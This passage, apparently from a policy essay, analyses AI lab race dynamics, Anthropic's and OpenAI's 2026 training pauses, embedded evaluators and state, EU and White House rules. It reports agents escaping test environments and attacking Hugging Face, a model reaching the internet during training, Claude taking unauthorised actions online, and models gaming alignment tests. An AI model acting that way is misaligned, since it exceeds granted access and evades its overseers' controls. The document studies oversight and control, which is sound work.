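- gave safety research a smaller share of their staff and computing power;
- weakened their safety frameworks, or used a competitor clause to do so;
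- released models whose safeguards outside testers found easier to defeat;
- gained customers and researchers from the lab that had paused.

These things also change for other reasons, so researchers would need to compare them with the trend before the pause. Internal records that give the pause as a reason for cutting a test would be much stronger evidence than a launch soon after the pause. The same checks could show that competitors had become more careful. Anthropic's policy cites no evidence of this kind and says the situation the company fears has not yet arisen, so its argument is a prediction for now.

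### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winning team's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's level of care, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

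A team gains 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gains 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of care that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the runner-up can win only by taking less care than *s* − *d*, so it can expect to gain at most about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect to gain *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its level of care at *d*/*e*, or takes full care if its lead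 is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows care of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves an 80 per cent risk.

This rule can also be applied to a lab's withdrawal. The table assumes three labs and an enmity of 0.5.

| Positions | Risk with all three | Risk if the leader withdraws | Risk if the runner-up withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, which is 0.1 ahead of the last lab | 20 per cent | 80 per cent | None |
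| Leader 0.1 ahead of the runner-up, which is 0.4 ahead of the last lab | 80 per cent | 20 per cent | None |

In this model, a lab with a large lead does harm by withdrawing if it leaves two close rivals to race each other. If the leader and the runner-up are close, the race becomes safer when either withdraws. If the lab in last place withdraws, nothing changes. Whether a lab can argue that stopping would do harm therefore depends on its position. The model supports Anthropic's commitment to take more care when it has a clear lead, because a lab in that position can do so and still stay ahead.

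The percentages only illustrate how the model works. In the model, all the teams have the same attitude to safety and differ only in ability, so it leaves out part of what Anthropic claims. A lab that was more careful on principle could make its victory safer than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out governments, agreements between labs, and safety research shared between teams.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about their abilities. A team that knows it is just behind can see that skipping a few precautions would win the race. Publishing exactly how capable an unreleased model is could have the same effect. Information about safeguards, which their analysis doesn't cover, might instead reassure competitors, and Anthropic needs this information to apply its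 own commitments.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei believes that Anthropic, by being careful, can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He calls his approach a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to match them, and published analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

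He admits to "a real tension" in this strategy, because the lead that gives a company more influence also speeds up the whole field. In the four-lab example, suppose three labs would each have a risk of 2.7 per cent without Anthropic, or about 7.9 per cent in total. If Anthropic joins them with a risk of 2 per cent, and its good practices lead the others to lower theirs to 2 per cent as well, the total is 7.8 per cent, which is only slightly safer. If the faster race then pushes the other three back up to 2.3 per cent, the total becomes 8.6 per cent, so Anthropic would have made the world more dangerous even though it improved its competitors' practices.

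There is some public evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. GovAI counts 11 other companies with such frameworks, and says the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anyone can check this evidence, unlike Amodei's stories about recruits. But governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies, and a company gives up far less by writing a policy than by delaying a model.

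A leader's example can also lower standards. GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without matching Anthropic's increased openness.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition attacked the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They share a distrust of Anthropic but are unlikely to agree on what it should do instead.

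In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of driving the race while describing self-improvement to investors as its "competitive advantage". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and press for laws that make competitors stop too. Such laws would avoid much of the danger of stopping alone, but only if they came soon enough and covered developers in other countries.

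Nate Soares, another signatory, is unsure whether being able to build a technology more safely than others justifies building it when it threatens everyone (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). But Soares argues that anyone who builds it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make this necessary. GovAI, which is friendlier to Anthropic, similarly concludes that if the problem is that no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposals for legislation go some way towards this.

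*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Amodei replied to criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the end of the commitment to pause, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. The comment also goes further than his own view, since he thinks a company can set an example without leading.

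Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, blocking many biological queries and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. These sacrifices count against the charge that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing. But a company can give up some revenue and still push its competitors to move faster, so they don't refute the charge that Anthropic drives the AI race.

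The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation on the day the new policy took effect. It is harder to say whether Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI replies that the exception for careless competitors had always made the commitment conditional, but adds that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic also removed the commitment without using the exception, before competitors had put it in the position it feared.

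Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and concludes that admitting the limits of a commitment is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow. GovAI is probably right about the old commitment, but the same reasoning makes the new ones less credible. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but that is when it would have the most to lose by delaying. Its board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

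## Delaying or stopping training

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed the development of new models in the second half of 2026, although each knew that its competitors could carry on. Three of their four pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. The fourth is Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
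| OpenAI, from July | The attack on Hugging Face, then signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and many other research jobs | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, longer for some jobs |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude in cybersecurity tests | Riskier reinforcement learning, and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, with some training still paused on 1 September |
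| OpenAI, September | A model in training got onto the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Over by 23 October |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks |

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have announced a comparable pause, although Meta also disclosed an autonomous hack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

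### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model when their agents escaped from a closed test onto the internet. They attacked Hugging Face because it might have models and data that would help them complete the test. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July and moved to shut them down.

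OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models for research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then checked the other jobs one by one. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Kahn dates this halt to late July. ABC News reported on 18 August that the halt was still to come. But OpenAI described it in the past tense that day, and Altman had already mentioned a pause in training by the end of July.

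OpenAI kept other work on hold for longer, partly because Astra, which had no part in the attack, might be rated Critical. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

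During the pause, OpenAI separated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from one another, and attacked its own defences to find weaknesses. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every use of models with tools, in training or elsewhere. The new system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which is a long time for software that can attack a company by itself.

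OpenAI gave a figure for the overhead from monitoring but not for any other overhead. It still launched Astra on 3 September, so any delay to that model was short.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model in training got onto the internet without permission. The model was supposed to search for information offline, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Though much less harmful than attacking a company, this happened only a month after OpenAI announced its improved security. OpenAI said the incident exposed a gap in its network restrictions, which suggests that two weeks had not been enough to find all the weaknesses.

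The second pause was broader. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said the company had stopped "all inference for our most capable models". Taken literally, this means OpenAI's staff could not run these models, even for research. If OpenAI had halted only training, they could have kept using the models to help build the next ones.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defences. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

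KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October OpenAI announced it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The announcement came 33 days after the incident, but training may have restarted earlier, so the pause could have been considerably shorter.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. According to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models and a lot of computing power to attack the new defences, and the models found new routes to the internet. This is good evidence that the pause was useful, because OpenAI found these weaknesses in a test rather than through another accident. But if each generation of models can find holes that engineers missed, OpenAI will have to repeat the test for every new generation.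 BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software that day.

### Anthropic's pause after its own incidents

That July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and in one case a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation gave the model internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Mythos 5 kept assuming it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was not.

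Anthropic responded by suspending outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and it briefly suspended its own tests too. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 1 September. The rest was waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

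In the meantime, Anthropic built a system that automatically blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. As described, this is stricter than OpenAI's monitoring, which gives staff time to investigate before they have to stop anything.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave security work to some of its pre-training researchers, and suspended new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. These moves were expensive, but not all of the expense came from the pause, because Nolan dates the first of them to April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

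### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's next delay came before pre-training began. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explains that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision.

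The delay applies to pre-training one model, not to all of Anthropic's research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas. Johnson reports that Amodei says he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

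Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. The financial cost is harder to estimate, since Anthropic can use the chips for something else in the meantime.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. The rise may not have been a response to the delay, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them. Anthropic had also told Mills earlier in November that it had delayed a pre-training run, so some investors may already have known.

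Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. The transfer of more than 100 people is better evidence of a sacrifice, because a lab that was just between training runs would have little reason to move them. An outside assessor could settle this by comparing Anthropic's schedule from before the decision with its records of how it used its chips.

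### Pausing before or after an accident

A lab that pauses training after an accident has a specific problem to fix. When an agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions in September, the company could find the gap, close it and test the repair. Managers can also justify the lost time more easily after an accident. But the damage has already happened, and the lab may repair only the fault that caused it. In July OpenAI improved its defences after one escape, but in September an agent got out through a remaining gap.

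The same problem applies to alignment. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place. His comment, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, was about OpenAI's decision in late September to halt the release of a new model, but it applies equally to training.

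A planned delay can come before training, when it is cheaper and safer. Once a lab has trained a model, it has spent most of the money, and a thief can steal the weights. If the lab improves its security first, it never has a valuable model with weak security. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, welcomed the summer's pauses but hoped that labs would next time act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Of the four delays, only Anthropic's in November did what Roon hoped for.

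It is hard to know when to end a planned delay. After a model escapes, the lab can at least check that the same route no longer works. If there has been no escape, the lab has to decide how good its security and alignment should be, and it has to do so while its competitors are training their own models.

### What would make a pause reduce risk

A pause reduces risk only if the lab is safer when it starts again, so the lab should say in advance what must change. Otherwise it may resume when the pressure to do so becomes too great. Before a pre-training run, for example, a lab could have an outside team spend a month trying to steal a test copy of a model's weights, and start the run only if the team failed.

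Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses of this kind to limits on computing power, because a lab that must improve its safeguards before it can continue has a reason to develop safer technology. The lab also has a reason to declare the work finished too early, so an outside body should confirm that the lab has met its condition for resuming training, and ideally help to set that condition.

A lab should also limit its other work on capabilities during the pause. Suppose it delays a 12-week pre-training run by six weeks, but its researchers keep making its algorithms more efficient. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient, or about 13.5 per cent more efficient in six weeks. The lab can then train an equally good model in 10.6 weeks, so the model arrives only 4.6 weeks late.

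| Other capability work during a six-week delay | Length of the later run | Actual delay to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 10.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| Algorithms improve 27-fold a year | 8.2 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

The last row shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to double Anthropic's overall progress if its computing power grew as usual. METR's estimate suggests the company may be close to that pace. The lab could also keep the run at 12 weeks and use the improvement to build a stronger model than planned. The calculation assumes researchers can apply every improvement to the new run at once, so the true savings would be smaller.

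The four pauses differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

| Pause | Stated condition for resuming | Limits on other capability work | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | New security rules for each job, but no published standard for alignment | Some: the largest run waited, while smaller ones continued | Outside groups studied the attack, but not the decision to resume |
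| Anthropic, summer | Security criteria for reassigned teams; review or better monitoring for paused training | Some: researchers moved to security, while other training continued | METR was to review the incidents after most training had resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Gap closed and defences tested again | Strong: staff could not use the most capable models | Apparently none |
| Anthropic, from November | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress | Some: more than 100 staff moved, while other research continued | None announced for the decision to start |

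OpenAI's September pause comes closest. It had a specific condition and restricted the models most useful for further research, but it lacked outside confirmation. Anthropic's November delay was better timed but has the vaguest condition. METR and other outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees', so they could check whether the company is ready in January, but Anthropic does not appear to have asked them to.

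Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a similar criticism of the summer's pauses. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said that labs still seemed to lack serious measures to prevent such incidents. OpenAI has since taken a preventive measure of this kind by cutting its training systems off from the internet.

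### Are these pauses too short?

A six-week pause is too short to pass a law or settle a hard question in alignment. If Anthropic's models improve twice as fast as before, the pause postpones about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, so the company gives up more, but everyone else gets no extra time to prepare. Denis Newman-Griffis, who researches AI in health at the University of Sheffield, doubts that slowing down is the right aim. Newman-Griffis says that the more AI companies talk about it, "the less change we see", and wants governments to set enforceable limits instead.

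The right length for a pause depends on the problem. A lab may need only a few days to close one gap in its network, and making it wait for months afterwards would do little for security. For a problem as difficult as detecting deception, a lab can't know in advance how long it needs, so a fixed length would be too short or too long. This is another reason to end a pause with a test rather than on a set date.

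### Do pauses merely defer the work?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intends to stop training for good. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei rejects a general halt. Every pause so far has only delayed the work. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its first pause, and Anthropic hopes to start its next training run in January.

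Deferral can still be worthwhile if the lab uses the time well. OpenAI's offline training environments and Anthropic's automatic blocking should protect later models too, whereas each company loses the weeks only once. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies and others in signing a public letter that supported a way to slow development. Ball says that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still allow much faster progress than today's. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes this view alongside a sceptic's joke that children will not agree on 19 December to leave their Christmas presents until February.

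Planned delays do have the weakness the joke describes. A lab that has bought the chips and promised investors a better model will find it hard to wait, especially when the danger is not yet visible. An accident makes the danger obvious, which may be why three of the four pauses followed one.

### Do they hand the lead to others?

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Their conduct suggests they can withstand some of that disadvantage. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

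The loss can also be smaller than the length of the pause. If Anthropic's algorithms improved at the normal rate during its six-week delay, its next model would be four to five weeks late. OpenAI had lost up to a month of training that autumn, so the two companies' relative positions may have changed little. That was partly luck, because OpenAI stopped for its own reasons and neither company could have relied on the other to stop.

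A lab that never plans a pause may also lose time. OpenAI had to halt training twice within three months because its agents escaped. If it had built its offline environments before July, it might have avoided both interruptions. A planned delay therefore sets a lab back less than it seems to if it prevents an unplanned one. This argument applies only to dangers that would interrupt the lab's own work. A lab gets no commercial reason to wait from it when the harm would fall on others, or when a model's misbehaviour would go unnoticed until after release.

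## Outside checks and rules for all labs

A lab may promise to wait even when it has no commercial reason to. Outside evaluators can check whether it keeps that promise, but they can't make its competitors wait too. That would require rules for every lab, and none of the main rules in force or due by early 2027 limits how fast a lab may improve its models.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

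Anthropic admitted its first team of outside evaluators in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

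Evaluators can check many promises about pace against a lab's records. If a lab promises to keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days, evaluators can look up which jobs used the model on each day. They can also check whether a training run stopped, what the chips were used for instead, and whether researchers who moved to safety work were still doing it a month later. These checks work only if the logs are complete, so evaluators also need a way to search for jobs missing from the logs.

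Judging whether a model is safe is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to game the test. AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute the way an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules.

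### Independence and the right to publish

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. According to EconoTimes, however, Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

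Gyges wrote before METR's team moved in, but six people are still very few for a company of Anthropic's size. The point about authority is the most serious, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is less convincing after November, when METR publicly concluded that the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

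Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic says they should hold no shares in the company they assess, but it pays its own evaluator, Accenture. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers who run the contract may still want to keep it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, every lab would pay into a common fund and someone other than the labs would choose the evaluators.

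Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to give outside assessors employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention the pledge. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed under the accord to hire external auditors, but the accord does not require them to give auditors anything close to employee-level access.

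### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it covers internal use separately. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of these risks.

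SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what goes in the framework. A company can easily comply by promising little, and it can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a frontier lab.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would qualify only under another part of the definition. For example, it would qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

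New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature first passed a stronger version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not from using it internally. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

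Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, they may find broken promises about internal models as well as public ones. But companies that release several models a year could release many more before the audits begin.

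### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

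The code goes further than the state laws on dangerous models. Its signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk. But each company proposes its own criteria, which don't have to include a maximum speed.

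The Act is weaker on models that a company never sells, because its duties apply to models on the European market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab might claim this exemption for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, but a regulator could reply that a model that helps build the lab's next product is essential to that product.

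Incident reporting has also been patchy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The article partly blames legal uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident, which determines whether a company must report it. Under the Act, a serious incident must involve actual harm, such as serious damage to property or to someone's health, so an agent that escapes from a test and does little damage might not count.

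### The White House Accord

The White House has preferred agreements to regulation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of protection: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

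The accord had no dates until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

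A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract with one, because the audit itself has no deadline. The auditor may also arrive a month before the company has any standards to audit against, and those standards are the company's own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do them.

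| Rule | Public release | Internal deployment | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published report on each new model | The framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | No limit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | No limit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine | No limit |
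| EU code of practice | A report to the AI Office and a decision based on the company's risk criteria | Covers development and use, but perhaps not models that stay internal | No limit, though automated research counts as a source of risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Depends on each company's standards | No limit |

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies disclose how well AI can do specific research tasks and how much of their own research they have automated. A government would need to know this before it could set a sensible limit.

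### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a US law that would regulate training and internal use directly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.
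- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a new model can work on its successors, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The testing rule has the strongest enforcement, because the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for this to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The principle on industry-wide pace is harder to turn into a rule. He would rather require labs to improve their safeguards before continuing than cap their computing power, so the pace would depend on how demanding the required safeguards were.

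In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei also says that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give states less freedom, letting federal law override their rules on the specific safety matters it covers.

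The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a law like Amodei's would need many Republican votes.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

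Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, whereas Amodei would limit how fast it improves. In their essay of 30 November, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

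*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For example, a model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

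Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and, unlike many benchmarks, doesn't become too easy as models improve. But labs would have to agree on a unit of text, because models divide text into tokens differently. A model that divides a text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8 per token predicts the whole text as well as one that divides it into 1,500 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Calculating perplexity per character would fix this. The text would also have to be secret, or a model could have memorised it.

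A harder problem is that a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while automating its research, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long research tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is also hard to translate into human terms. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task.

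OpenAI partly avoids these problems by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin points out, the essay does not say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

### A standards body and the employees' letter

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry. Siegler (2026) says in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Common tests would make it harder for a lab to choose the ones its model passes. The tests would slow a lab down only if it had to pass them before going ahead, and they would affect the pace of research only if that requirement covered internal use as well as release.

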